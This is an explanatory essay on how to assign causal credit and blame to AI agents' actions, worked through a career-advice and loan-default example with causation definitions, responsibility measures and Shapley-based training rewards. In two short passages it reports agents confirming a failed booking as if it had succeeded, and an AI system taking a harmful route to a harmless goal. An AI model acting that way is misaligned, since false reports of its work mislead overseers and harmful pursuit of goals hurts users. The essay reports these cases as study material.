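Suppose half of the users have already signed for the loan when they ask for advice. The assistant advises 80% of these borrowers to quit, but only 20% of the other users. Among users who quit, 84% default, compared with 4% of those who stay. This gap of 80 percentage points overstates the true effect of 50, because most of the people who quit already had a loan. If the log records the loan, the developer can measure the gap separately for borrowers and non-borrowers. It is 80 points for borrowers and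 20 for non-borrowers, which averages out at 50.

This correction works only if the loan is the only difference that matters. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that random assignment balances the groups on average, even for traits nobody measured. Without random assignment, researchers have to assume they measured every trait that affects both the treatment and the outcome, and they can't test that assumption with the data.

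Positivity is easier to check, but an agent that always gives the same advice violates it completely. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a minimal example where an agent never takes one of its two actions. The unused action would always succeed in one environment and always fail in another, but the records from both environments are identical. Training can create this problem by making an agent more consistent. Mahale warns that resampling the step doesn't help, because the agent makes the same choice again and the estimated effect is zero, as is the advantage.

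**Delay** adds a condition about which users drop out before their outcomes are recorded. *Guidelines and Best Practices for the Use of Targeted Maximum Likelihood* requires that nothing unmeasured affects both whether researchers lose track of someone and what happens to that person. Users of a career assistant who default may well cancel their subscriptions. If 60 of 100 users who quit their jobs default and half of those 60 disappear, the developer sees 30 defaults among the remaining 70 users, or 43% instead of 60%. The developer may also release a new version of the assistant during the delay, which would change the later conduct that the credit depends on.

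**Interference** means that one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Suppose a town has 100 vacancies, and in a trial the assistant advises 100 people to quit their jobs, and all of them find work. If the developer then gives the same advice to 1,000 people, 900 of them will not find work. Interference is built into recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a causal model in which each recommendation depends on every user's past ratings, and a user's ratings may depend on other people's.

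**People also react to the agent.** If people hear that the assistant usually recommends quitting, those who have already decided to resign may come to it for encouragement. The advice then changes fewer decisions than the old records suggest. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this for systems that keep learning. Researchers can identify the effect of a piece of training data from logs if the system influences the world only through its actions, but not if the world also responds, in some unknown way, to how the system has changed.

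### Scores from critics and judges

A developer who can't measure an effect can still use a model to estimate it. The model can be a learned critic, which is a network trained to predict the reward, or a language-model judge, which reads the run and scores each step. Zhang treats both kinds of score as predictions until someone checks them against an intervention. In the hidden-coin example, a critic that fits the log perfectly gives both actions a value of 1, so its estimate of the effect is zero in both worlds. *SynAct* (2026) scores decisions by how strongly choices are associated with outcomes, and warns that a hidden variable can give a high score to an action that wasn't responsible.

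A judge's choice of which step to blame can also depend on whether it sees what happened afterwards. In a test by He and colleagues, a judge picked the step to blame in 70 runs, both with and without access to what happened after each step. In 59 of the 70 runs, it blamed a later step when it had access than when it didn't, and the average shift was more than half the length of the run. When it could see the whole run, 90% of its choices were steps that used or revealed a correct file, although only 41% of all steps did so. The judge was good at finding relevant steps, but a relevant step may make no difference to the result.

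A well-written message can also mislead a judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes runs in which an agent politely confirms a booking that failed. In a simulator, the database can be checked to see whether the booking went through, but on a live system some checks would require issuing a real refund or placing a real order.

Even when the true rewards are known, a judge that disagrees with them may not be wrong. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judges compared attempts to land a simulated craft. They were essentially perfect when one attempt ended in a crash, but when one craft had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed with the reward in only 62% to 66% of cases. Much of that disagreement arose because the reward did not quite match the stated goal, so the judges' preference was reasonable.

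The useful check is to run real branches, or a randomised trial, on a sample of cases and see whether the judge predicts the differences in outcome. Passing this check on database searches is no evidence that the judge is accurate about career advice.

### What randomisation, simulation and bounds can recover

One reply is that a developer can learn an average effect by randomising the advice, without restoring anyone's state. In the hidden-coin example, the developer could replace the hidden coin with one unrelated to the user's company. In world A, everyone told to quit would then remain solvent, but only half of those told to stay would. In world B, the results would be reversed.

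Sawarni and colleagues show that randomization works inside agent runs. In a simulated shop, they randomly chose before each tool call whether a stronger model would review it. From 2,280 runs, they estimated the gains from nine review policies, then tried each policy directly. The direct result fell within the estimated range for eight of the nine. Estimation is harder in long runs. If an agent reaches ten more decision points and each has a 50% chance of review, only one run in 1,024 will, on average, have no later reviews. The researchers therefore had to make extra assumptions about how effects vary to estimate what happens without later reviews.

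A developer can randomise only what it controls, and should not randomly choose which people to tell to quit their jobs. Randomising whether the assistant asks about debts before giving advice would be more acceptable. A later section covers field experiments of this kind that researchers have run on social media feeds. Randomisation doesn't prevent dropout or interference, though, so the trial in the town with 100 vacancies would still be misleading.

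Simulation can answer questions about a single case, but its answers are only as accurate as its model of the world. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) argues that complex, partly hidden environments are hard to model, and instead uses facts that emerge later to separate skill from luck. In the paper's example, Alice plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. Once Megan's skill is known, Alice should get little credit for the win.

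In the loan case, the user's default gave the advice a score of −0.65. Allowing for the slump changes the score to −0.25, and allowing for the loan as well changes it to 0, because the user would have defaulted either way. The average over all users who quit remains −0.25, so these adjustments reduce noise without adding bias. But this holds only if the advice did not influence the events being allowed for. If the bank calls people because they have resigned, allowing for the loan hides part of the harm.

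Bounds give a range instead of a single number. In the hidden-coin example, the half of users who were told to quit all stayed solvent. If everyone had been told to quit, between 50% and 100% would have stayed solvent, and the same range applies to the advice to stay. The effect is therefore between −1/2 and +1/2, with worlds A and B at the two ends. For a yes-or-no outcome, bounds based only on such records always include zero, so they can't show whether an action helped. Further assumptions can narrow the bounds. For example, if the developer knows that staying never ruins anyone, the effect is between −1/2 and 0.

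Even a perfect experiment gives only a range of answers to questions about individuals. A trial of the loan case would reveal the default rates, 60% after quitting and 10% after staying, but not the equation behind them. Based on the rates alone, of every 60 people who default after quitting, anywhere from 50 to all 60 could have avoided default by staying.

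## When an event counts as a cause of one particular outcome

A post-incident reviewer has to explain one default, but under the but-for test the default has no cause. Many people have tried to define a better test. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2015) mentions hundreds of papers in philosophy, law, economics, physics and computer science that propose or criticise definitions of causation.

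### When one cause gets there first

The but-for test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the outcome before a backup can. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, plainly broke the bottle, but it fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later if she hadn't thrown.

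The same thing can happen with advice. Suppose the slump never comes, and the user defaults because of the resignation and the loan. Suppose that if the assistant had advised staying, the user would have asked a second assistant, which would have advised quitting. The first assistant's developer can truthfully say that the user would have defaulted anyway. If the but-for test were the only test, every developer whose rivals give the same bad advice would have this defence.

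### Halpern's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015. Every version starts from a structural causal model M and a context u, which fixes the background facts that the model's equations do not explain. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ (phi) be the outcome. Under the 2015 definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold.

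- **AC1:** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2:** There is an alternative x′, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at w prevents the outcome. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The square brackets contain the changes to the model, ¬ means "not", and ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in that model and context. AC3 rules out causes that include unnecessary events. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together also count as a cause.

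AC2 is the but-for test, except that the reviewer may freeze some facts as they actually were. In the bottle example, the model needs a variable for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. Suzy's rock hit first, so Billy's did not hit. If the reviewer freezes the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw doesn't save the bottle, whatever the reviewer freezes, because Suzy's rock still hits.

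The same step defeats the developer's defence. The second assistant in fact said nothing, so we hold its silence fixed. If we then change the first assistant's advice, the user keeps the job and does not default.

In the original loan case, where all three events happen, changing Q to 0 does not prevent the default, even if the loan or the slump is held at its actual value. The resignation is therefore not a cause by itself. Changing both Q and L to 0 leaves only the slump, and the user does not default. Since neither change is enough alone, AC3 holds, and the resignation and the loan together are a cause. Each of the other two pairs of events is also a cause.

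Halpern calls each event in such a set "part of a cause" and notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes. Without the slump, the resignation and the loan would each have been a cause on its own, because anything that passes the but-for test also passes AC2 with nothing frozen. The definition therefore distinguishes a default that needed the advice from one that would have happened without it.

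### Earlier versions and the NESS test

The 2001 and 2005 definitions let the reviewer set other variables to values they never had, as long as the suspected cause still produces the outcome under those changes. In the loan case, the reviewer can suppose there was no slump. The user then defaults after quitting but not after staying, so the resignation is a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, the loan and the slump are each causes too.

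This freedom can produce strange results. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate also stood and got no votes, the earlier definitions count the two people who voted against the winner as causes of the win. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, the vote would have been 9–2–8. One of the two people who voted against the winner could then have created a tie by switching to the third candidate too. The 2015 definition rejects this argument because those eight supporters didn't actually switch.

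The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In Halpern's reconstruction, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been without that event. The resignation and the loan were together sufficient for the default, and the loan alone was not, so the resignation is a cause. By the same reasoning, the loan and the slump are also causes.

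"Sufficient" is hard to define. In an example of Wright's, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for death, which would make the poisoning a cause. Wright answers that the set of sufficient conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that adding this condition makes the set no more sufficient, because she dies either way. If the condition belongs in the set, perhaps the set should also include that she had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote. Halpern thinks a proper definition of sufficiency would need some of the tools of structural equations.

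| Test | The default | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for, one event at a time | No cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| 2015 definition | Each pair of events is a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| 2001 and 2005 definitions | Each event is a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| NESS | Each event is a cause | Cause | Depends on the meaning of "sufficient" |

Nobody has proved any of these definitions correct, and Halpern says that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) derives a definition from what the concept of actual causation contributes to learning and communicating a causal model, and tries to avoid relying on intuitions about examples. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that some authors have stopped looking for a single definition and accept several.

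For the loan default, the choice of definition affects the wording of a finding more than its substance. One reviewer may write that the advice was a cause and another that it was part of a cause, even though they agree about the facts. A finding is therefore hard to interpret unless the reviewer names the definition used.

### The same equations with different verdicts

Some disagreements are more fundamental. Suppose lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. It seems reasonable to call both causes. Now suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The person survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so the equation has the same form as the one for the fire. Yet most people would deny that the antidote saved anyone.

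Any test that uses only the equations has to treat the two cases alike. The antidote counts as a cause of survival under the earlier definitions, and as part of a cause under the 2015 definition. By the same logic, an AI agent that blocks a type of attack nobody launched would get credit for keeping the network safe.

Halpern and Hitchcock separate the two cases with the normality ranking described earlier. A "witness" is an imagined situation that shows that the outcome depends on the suspected cause. It counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened, and the best cause is the one with the most normal witness. The witness for the antidote contains poison and no antidote, while the actual situation contains an antidote and no poison. Both are abnormal, but in different ways, and neither is at least as normal as the other. So the witness doesn't count, and the antidote is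 not a cause.

The ranking matters most for omissions. Suppose a neighbour does not water some flowers during hot weather and they die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D be 1 if they die, so that D = H × (1 − W). The heat and the neighbour's failure to water both pass the but-for test. Some philosophers hold that omissions are never causes, others that they are, and others that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock reproduce each of these views by changing only the ranking.

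An AI assistant's omissions can be analyzed the same way. Suppose again that there is no slump, and that the assistant would have advised the user to stay in their job if it had checked their savings (C). The user defaults (D) if there is a loan (L) and no check, so D = L × (1 − C). The developer may argue that assistants normally just answer the question. If so, a situation in which this one asks about savings is less normal than what happened, so it cannot be a witness, and the omission is not a cause. The user's lawyer may argue that anyone who advises on a resignation should ask about savings. If so, the same situation can be a witness, and the omission is a cause. The two sides agree about every event and equation but disagree about what is normal.

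"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. With a new technology, the two can easily differ. The reviewer might find from the logs that assistants rarely ask about savings, even though the developer's rules require it. If the reviewer judges only by frequency, a fault that every assistant shares will count as normal and therefore not as a cause.

Many philosophers think that such judgements have no place in a theory of causation. David Lewis dismissed picking out one cause as "invidious discrimination". Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are the objective part. They argue that norms belong in judgements about actual causes because people look for those causes partly to decide what to correct. They add that norms can be criticised rationally, and that a lawyer who relies on one has to defend it.

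### What experiments show about these judgements

Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which people read about a receptionist who lets administrative assistants take pens from a desk but repeatedly asks professors not to. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, leaving none, and the receptionist can't write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to +3, people agreed that the professor caused the problem (2.2) and disagreed that the assistant did (−1.2).

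Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and got 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. On that scale, the original ratings would be 6.2 and 2.8. The gap shrank from 3.4 points to about 1.5. It was still statistically significant, but people were neutral on average about whether the professor caused the problem. When the story allowed professors to take pens too, the professor's rating was 3.0 and the assistant's was 3.53. The assistant's rating rose by a point although the assistant had done nothing different.

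Norms therefore seem to affect people's judgements about causes, but less than it first appeared. People also seem to judge possible causes against one another. If they do the same for AI incidents, a developer who persuades people that its assistant behaved normally will also make the bank look more like the cause.

The evidence about AI is less clear. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gave an AI system a harmless goal, and the system chose a harmful way to pursue it, which lost money. Participants rated the system as more of a cause than the user. They may have done so because the system broke a norm, because it acted closer in time to the loss, or because they thought it could foresee the result. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned broken norms and 26% mentioned intent or foresight. To isolate the effect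 of norms, an experiment would have to change only whether the system had permission to act as it did.

Reviewers also have to guard against prejudice. Halpern and Hitchcock cite work by the psychologist Mark Alicke showing that people are more likely to say someone caused a bad outcome when they have a low opinion of that person. A reviewer who distrusts AI could likewise be too quick to say that an assistant caused a bad outcome.

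### When agents respond to one another

In a system with several agents, changing one agent's action may change what the others do next. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this problem in a standard model of teamwork. In this model, agents act step by step, each sees only part of the situation, and chance affects what happens next.

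Such a model gives the probability of each next state, but does not say what would have happened in a particular run if an agent had acted differently. The researchers therefore convert it into a structural causal model, in which each state S is a fixed function g of the previous state, the agents' previous actions A and some random noise U:

Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

Similar equations produce each agent's action from its information state, which is whatever the agent bases its decision on. To find out what would have happened under a different action, the researchers change the action, keep the noise from the original run and recalculate everything that follows. However, as with the default rates in the loan trial, different functions can fit the same probabilities but give different results for the changed action, so the researchers have to assume a particular family of functions.

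Even with a complete model, Halpern's definition can give a doubtful answer. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or wine, and an assassin sees which drink is safe and poisons the other. The bodyguard protects the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poisoning of the wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But the assassin chose the wine only because the antidote was in the water, and the victim would have died whatever the bodyguard did. A security agent that can guard only one of two servers is in the same position if the attacker can see which one it guards.

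Normality does not solve this. If poisoning the protected drink is abnormal, then no witness counts, and the death has no cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead look for a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the changed run as in the actual one. Otherwise, the action is only a condition. Under this definition, the assassin's action is a cause of the death and the bodyguard's is not.

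A language-model agent's information state is roughly the text in its context. A developer can log that text, but nobody has such a log for the user or the bank's sales agent.

The researchers compared the definitions on 250 simulated card games that a team of two agents failed to win. In most of the six-card games, at least two of the team's 12 moves were parts of causes under Halpern's definition but conditions under the new one. The researchers judged these verdicts by their own criteria, so the figures measure how often the definitions disagree, not how often Halpern's is wrong.

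The list of causes can also be long. In one five-card draw, the team made only ten moves, but nine different causes met the new definition. The researchers found them by searching through all the alternatives, assuming they knew every policy and all the random noise. Halpern proved that checking whether even a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large model.

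*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) turns a causal model into a game and connects Halpern's causes to groups of agents that had a strategy to prevent the outcome while everyone else behaved as the model predicts. In the loan case, the assistant and the bank could have prevented the default only by acting together. The connection is less direct when Halpern's definition holds a fact fixed. Suzy's throw counts as a cause of the bottle breaking, but she could not have saved the bottle by holding back her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it.

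*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts NESS to settings where several agents act and chance affects the outcome. An agent is responsible if it belongs to a group whose strategies guarantee the outcome, and the other members' strategies alone would not guarantee it. This condition is so strict that neither the assistant nor the bank would meet it if quitting and borrowing made default 99% likely instead of certain.

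Mu and Najib therefore also measure how much each agent raises the probability of the outcome. In their example, two self-driving cars crash on a snowy road because neither brakes. The first car's brakes would have worked 80% of the time and the second's 40%, so their scores are 0.64 and 0.24. These scores are Shapley values, which the next section explains.

### Who chose the variables?

Every verdict so far depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern shows that adding variables to the forest fire model can change which events count as causes of the fire, even though the fire still starts under the same conditions. Adding variables to the loan default model can change its causes in the same way.

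Suppose the user's lawyer adds a variable E, which is 1 if the user stays in the job but the loan and the slump both happen. The user now defaults if E = 1, or if the user quits and at least one of the other two events happens. This rule gives the same outcomes as the old equation. E was actually 0, and AC2 allows the lawyer to hold it at that value. Staying in the job then prevents the default, so the resignation is a cause by itself.

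The assistant's developer can respond by adding a variable T, which is 1 if the resignation decides the outcome because exactly one of the other two events happens. The user then defaults if T = 1, or if the loan and the slump both happen. T was also 0, and holding it there makes the loan and the slump each a cause, while the resignation is not even part of a cause.

| Model | Causes of the default under the 2015 definition |
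|---|---|
| Original | Each pair of events |
| Lawyer's, with E | The resignation alone; the loan and the slump together |
| Developer's, with T | The loan alone; the slump alone |

All three models make the same predictions about who defaults, so data on resignations, loans, slumps and defaults can't show which is right.

Halpern considers this flexibility a feature, because modellers who care how an outcome came about can show it by adding a variable. Halpern also argues that an explicit model lets people dispute how best to describe the world, which is what they should be disputing. When a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash, a road engineer may focus on the sharp bend and a politician on the legal drinking age, and both may learn something useful.

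This reply works well for people who want to prevent the next accident, since they can act on several causes at once. It is less helpful to a reviewer who must decide between the lawyer and the developer. Because the models are explicit, the reviewer can see exactly where they differ and ask each side why its extra variable matters, but the answers may not settle the dispute.

A reviewer can at least limit the choice of variables. In the bottle example, the extra variables stand for events that a camera could film, whereas E and T only combine events already in the model. The reviewer could accept only variables that describe separate, recorded events, and could settle the list before anyone works out the verdict.

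Whether an event counts as a cause can also depend on which values a variable can take. In another of Wright's examples, one company releases 15 units of waste and another releases 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. Under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions, the second company is a cause only if the first could have released some smaller amount, such as 4 units. Halpern suggests looking at the options the first company really had. If it could only turn the flow on or off, the model should include only 0 and 15, but if it could adjust the flow, the model should also include the values in between.

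A language model can write almost anything, so there is nearly always some advice that would have prevented the harm. To keep the test meaningful, the reviewer has to limit the alternatives to advice the assistant could reasonably have been expected to give, and deciding what was reasonable to expect is again a judgement about norms.

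## Dividing one outcome among several contributors

A definition of actual cause gives only a yes-or-no answer. Under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions, every supporter of a candidate who wins an election 11–0 is a cause of the win, and so is every supporter of a candidate who wins 6–5. Comparing causes, splitting a bill or training a team of agents requires a number for each contributor.

### Degree of responsibility

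Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), built such a number on top of the earlier definitions. An event that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. A cause has a degree of responsibility of

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the event decisive. In the 6–5 election, any supporter could have reversed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

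In the loan case, removing either the loan or the slump would make the resignation decisive. So k is 1, and the resignation has a responsibility of 1/2, as do the loan and the slump. Without the slump, the resignation and the loan would each have had a responsibility of 1.

These numbers don't have to add up to 1, so they are not shares of the outcome. The six winning voters in the 6–5 election have a total responsibility of 6, and the three events in the loan case have a total of 1.5. If a different person had caused each of those three events, and a court made each person pay a fraction of the loss equal to their responsibility, it would collect 150% of the loss.

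Halpern admits that the definition is naive. Suppose one voter controls a block of 8 votes and another a block of 3, and both back the winner. If they can't split their blocks, only the larger block is a cause. If they can, the smaller block would become decisive after a 4–4 split of the larger one, so it has a responsibility of 1/2. Its responsibility would still be 1/2 if it had one vote and the larger block had 1,000. One possible repair is to use the fraction of possible changes to the larger block's votes that would make the smaller block decisive, which is 3/8 in the first example. Halpern cites experiments in which people seemed to judge responsibility by something like the original rule, and later work suggesting that they also consider how many ways an event could have been decisive.

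### Degree of blame

Responsibility depends on what happened, which the agent may have had no way of knowing. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given what it knew. In Halpern's example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

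On the day of the advice, there was a 0.1 chance that both the loan and the slump would happen, which would give the resignation a responsibility of 1/2. There was a 0.5 chance that exactly one would happen, which would give it a responsibility of 1. The assistant's degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. This is slightly more than the causal effect of 0.5, because it includes some blame for defaults that would have happened anyway.

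The result changes with the information the reviewer attributes to the assistant.

| What the assistant knew | Calculation | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Only the general odds | 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 | 0.55 |
| The user had already signed for the loan | 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.9 |
| The user had no loan and would not get one | 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 |
| Everything that later happened | 1 × 1/2 | 0.5 |

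A lawyer would argue for 0.9 if the user had already signed and the assistant should have asked. The formula can't settle that argument, because it can be applied to any set of beliefs. An assistant that ruled out any link between quitting and default would have a degree of blame of 0 relative to its own beliefs, so a reviewer who used those beliefs would reward ignorance. Halpern notes that different legal theories have judged blame by what a person believed beforehand, should have believed, or believed afterwards.

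### The Shapley value

To divide a fixed total, researchers usually turn to a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Let v(S) be the outcome when only the contributors in group S take part. With n contributors in all, the share of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of the group. In other words, contributors join one at a time in a random order, each gets the change that occurs when it joins, and the formula averages over all the orders.

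In the loan case, the default occurs when the second event is added. Each event comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3.

The Shapley value has three properties that make it attractive as a way to share:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole outcome.
- **Symmetry:** contributors who make the same difference to every group get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a contributor who never makes a difference gets nothing.

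The Shapley value shares these three properties with a rule that splits the total equally among everyone who ever makes a difference, although *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) presents the Shapley value as the only rule that has them. Shapley's original proof of uniqueness also required additivity, which means that a contributor's share of two outcomes combined is the sum of its shares of each. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) instead uses a condition that the economist Peyton Young proposed in 1985. Under this condition, a contributor's share depends only on the differences that contributor makes, and never falls when they grow. Only the Shapley value satisfies this condition along with efficiency and symmetry.

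### Choosing the contributors

The formula can divide an outcome only after someone has listed the contributors. If the reviewer treats the slump as a fixed background fact, either the resignation or the loan is enough to cause a default, so the assistant and the sales agent get 1/2 each. If the reviewer also counts the user's decision to follow the advice as a separate contribution, the resignation requires both the advice and the decision, so the assistant and the user get 1/6 each.

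| Contributors | Assistant | Sales agent | Slump | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, sales agent, slump | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| Assistant, sales agent | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| Assistant, sales agent, slump, user | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Assistant alone | 0 | – | – | – |

In the last row, the loan and the slump are both background facts, so the default would happen without the assistant and there is nothing left to divide.

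Every row uses the same equation and the same facts, so no further measurement could show which is right. Choosing between them requires a judgement about what the shares are for. An economist explaining why defaults rose that year would include the slump. But if the shares determine who pays, including the slump leaves its third of the loss with the user, because no one can be charged for it. Excluding the slump moves that third to the assistant's developer and the bank. Any percentage split depends on the same judgement, including the California jury's 70/30 division between Meta and Google.

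### Rewards for agents that work together

A fair share of an outcome can be a bad training signal. Suppose a developer penalises the assistant by its Shapley share of each default, counting all three events. Among users who quit, 10% default with both the loan and the slump, and the assistant's share is 1/3. Another 50% default with only one of them, and its share is 1/2. The average penalty per user who quits is 0.28, but quitting raises the default rate by 0.5. If leaving a bad job were worth 0.4 of a default to the user, training would favour advice to quit, even though it does more harm than good.

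Researchers who trained teams of agents had already dealt with this problem. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed **difference rewards**, which give each agent the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent's action:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

Here G is the team's result and G₋ᵢ is the result with agent i's action removed or replaced by a default. The agent can't affect G₋ᵢ, so it can raise its own reward only by raising G. This reward is in effect a but-for test. If the default action is advice to stay, the assistant's reward averages −0.5 over all users who quit, which matches the causal effect.

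COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, applied the idea to neural networks. During training, a central critic estimates the value of the whole team's actions. COMA then subtracts a baseline for each agent. This baseline is the average value across the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one, with the other agents' actions unchanged. The critic can estimate the values of these alternatives without rerunning the task.

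Zhang points out that COMA and similar methods assume a fixed set of actions, which makes them hard to adapt to agents that write text. C3, a recent method, scores a language-model agent by comparing results with and without it. The result without the agent usually comes from a language model's estimate rather than a rerun of the task, so the score is only as accurate as that estimate.

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains teams of language models that use tools. Each agent's reward combines the team's accuracy, a Shapley-style credit for that agent, and a score for its use of tools. Zhang reports average improvements of 23.7% over single-agent baselines and 14.1% over multi-agent ones. Those figures are for the full reward, so they don't show how much the Shapley-style credit adds. Zhang also notes that current methods give no credit for sending a teammate a useful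 message.

### Separating skill from luck

A single agent's actions also jointly contribute to a result. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides a run's return among its actions by Shapley value. To find what a group of actions contributed, the algorithm reruns the task in a simulator, replacing those actions with choices from a baseline policy. The group's contribution is the original return minus the new one. When the rerun reaches the same state and takes the same action as the original run, the algorithm reuses what happened next. Otherwise, it draws new random events.

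Li and colleagues set four requirements for credit:

- **Causal admissibility:** an action that has no effect on the outcome gets no credit.
- **Causal power:** an action that does have an effect gets some credit.
- **Causal normality:** an action gets more credit when the baseline that it improves on is more probable.
- **Causal effect scaling:** with the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

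They try to prove that their credits meet all four, but the argument for causal power doesn't account for positive and negative contributions cancelling out. Suppose an agent writes a date in American format and later reads it in American format, while the baseline would use European format both times. Changing either step alone ruins the task, but changing both does no harm. Each step contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0 even though it was decisive.

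The credits then replace the original rewards in training. They add up to the run's return minus the return of a rerun in which the baseline chooses every action. Li and colleagues prove that this **reward redistribution** leaves the expected training update, and therefore the best policy, unchanged. It is meant to speed up learning, because an early action can get credit after a single run, whereas simple TD learning passes credit back one step per run. A run of 100 actions has about 10³⁰ possible groups, so the algorithm tests only a small sample, sometimes one group per run.

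How much credit each step gets depends on the **baseline policy** it is measured against. In a small grid world called DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, which takes 13 steps. If the baseline moves at random, nearly every step gets similar credit, because every step had to be right. If the baseline heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost none, because the baseline would have taken them too. In training, the baseline is the agent's own current policy, so an action that the agent always takes gets no credit, as with the advantage.

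SkillLuck tests whether a method can distinguish a good decision from a lucky one. The first of 100 actions selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the final action determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward, and the agent's later actions have no effect. The final action should therefore get no credit on the luck branch, and the first action should get more credit for leading to a skilful success than for leading to the coin toss. Of the methods Li and colleagues compared, only their own assigned credit correctly in both cases.

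The new method's accuracy helped most when rewards were noisy. Without noise, several older methods learned the task at least as reliably. With random noise with a standard deviation of 3 added to every reward, the new method beat all ten alternatives.

Combinatorial Lock tests delayed rewards. The agent must make between 5 and 25 correct choices in a row to earn the full reward, and at every step it can take a shortcut worth about half as much. Only the new method worked beyond 10 steps, and only when it also replayed the parts of past runs with the largest credits. Its performance fell on the longest chains because random replacements almost always break a long sequence. It learned from fewer real runs but needed 16 simulated reruns for each one, so it didn't reduce the total amount of simulation. Every method started with one perfect run in memory, so the test measured how well they learn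 from a success but not whether they can find one.

All these environments are small enough to list every state, and DoorKey has only 400. The method also needs a simulator it can reset, which rules out most tasks involving real people.

Even with a perfect simulator, a reviewer could not use the method to determine whether the advice made a difference to this user. Suppose the advice is the only action to score, and the assistant advises quitting half the time. Half of the reruns repeat the advice, and the user defaults again. In the other half, the user stays, which is a new state, so the algorithm redraws the loan and the slump, and the user defaults with a probability of 0.1. The average return is −0.55, so the advice gets a credit of −1 − (−0.55) = −0.45, although this user would have defaulted anyway. Over all users who quit, the average credit is −0.25, the same as the advantage. A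 developer can use that average, but the individual score depends on the assumption that a different decision would have changed the user's luck.

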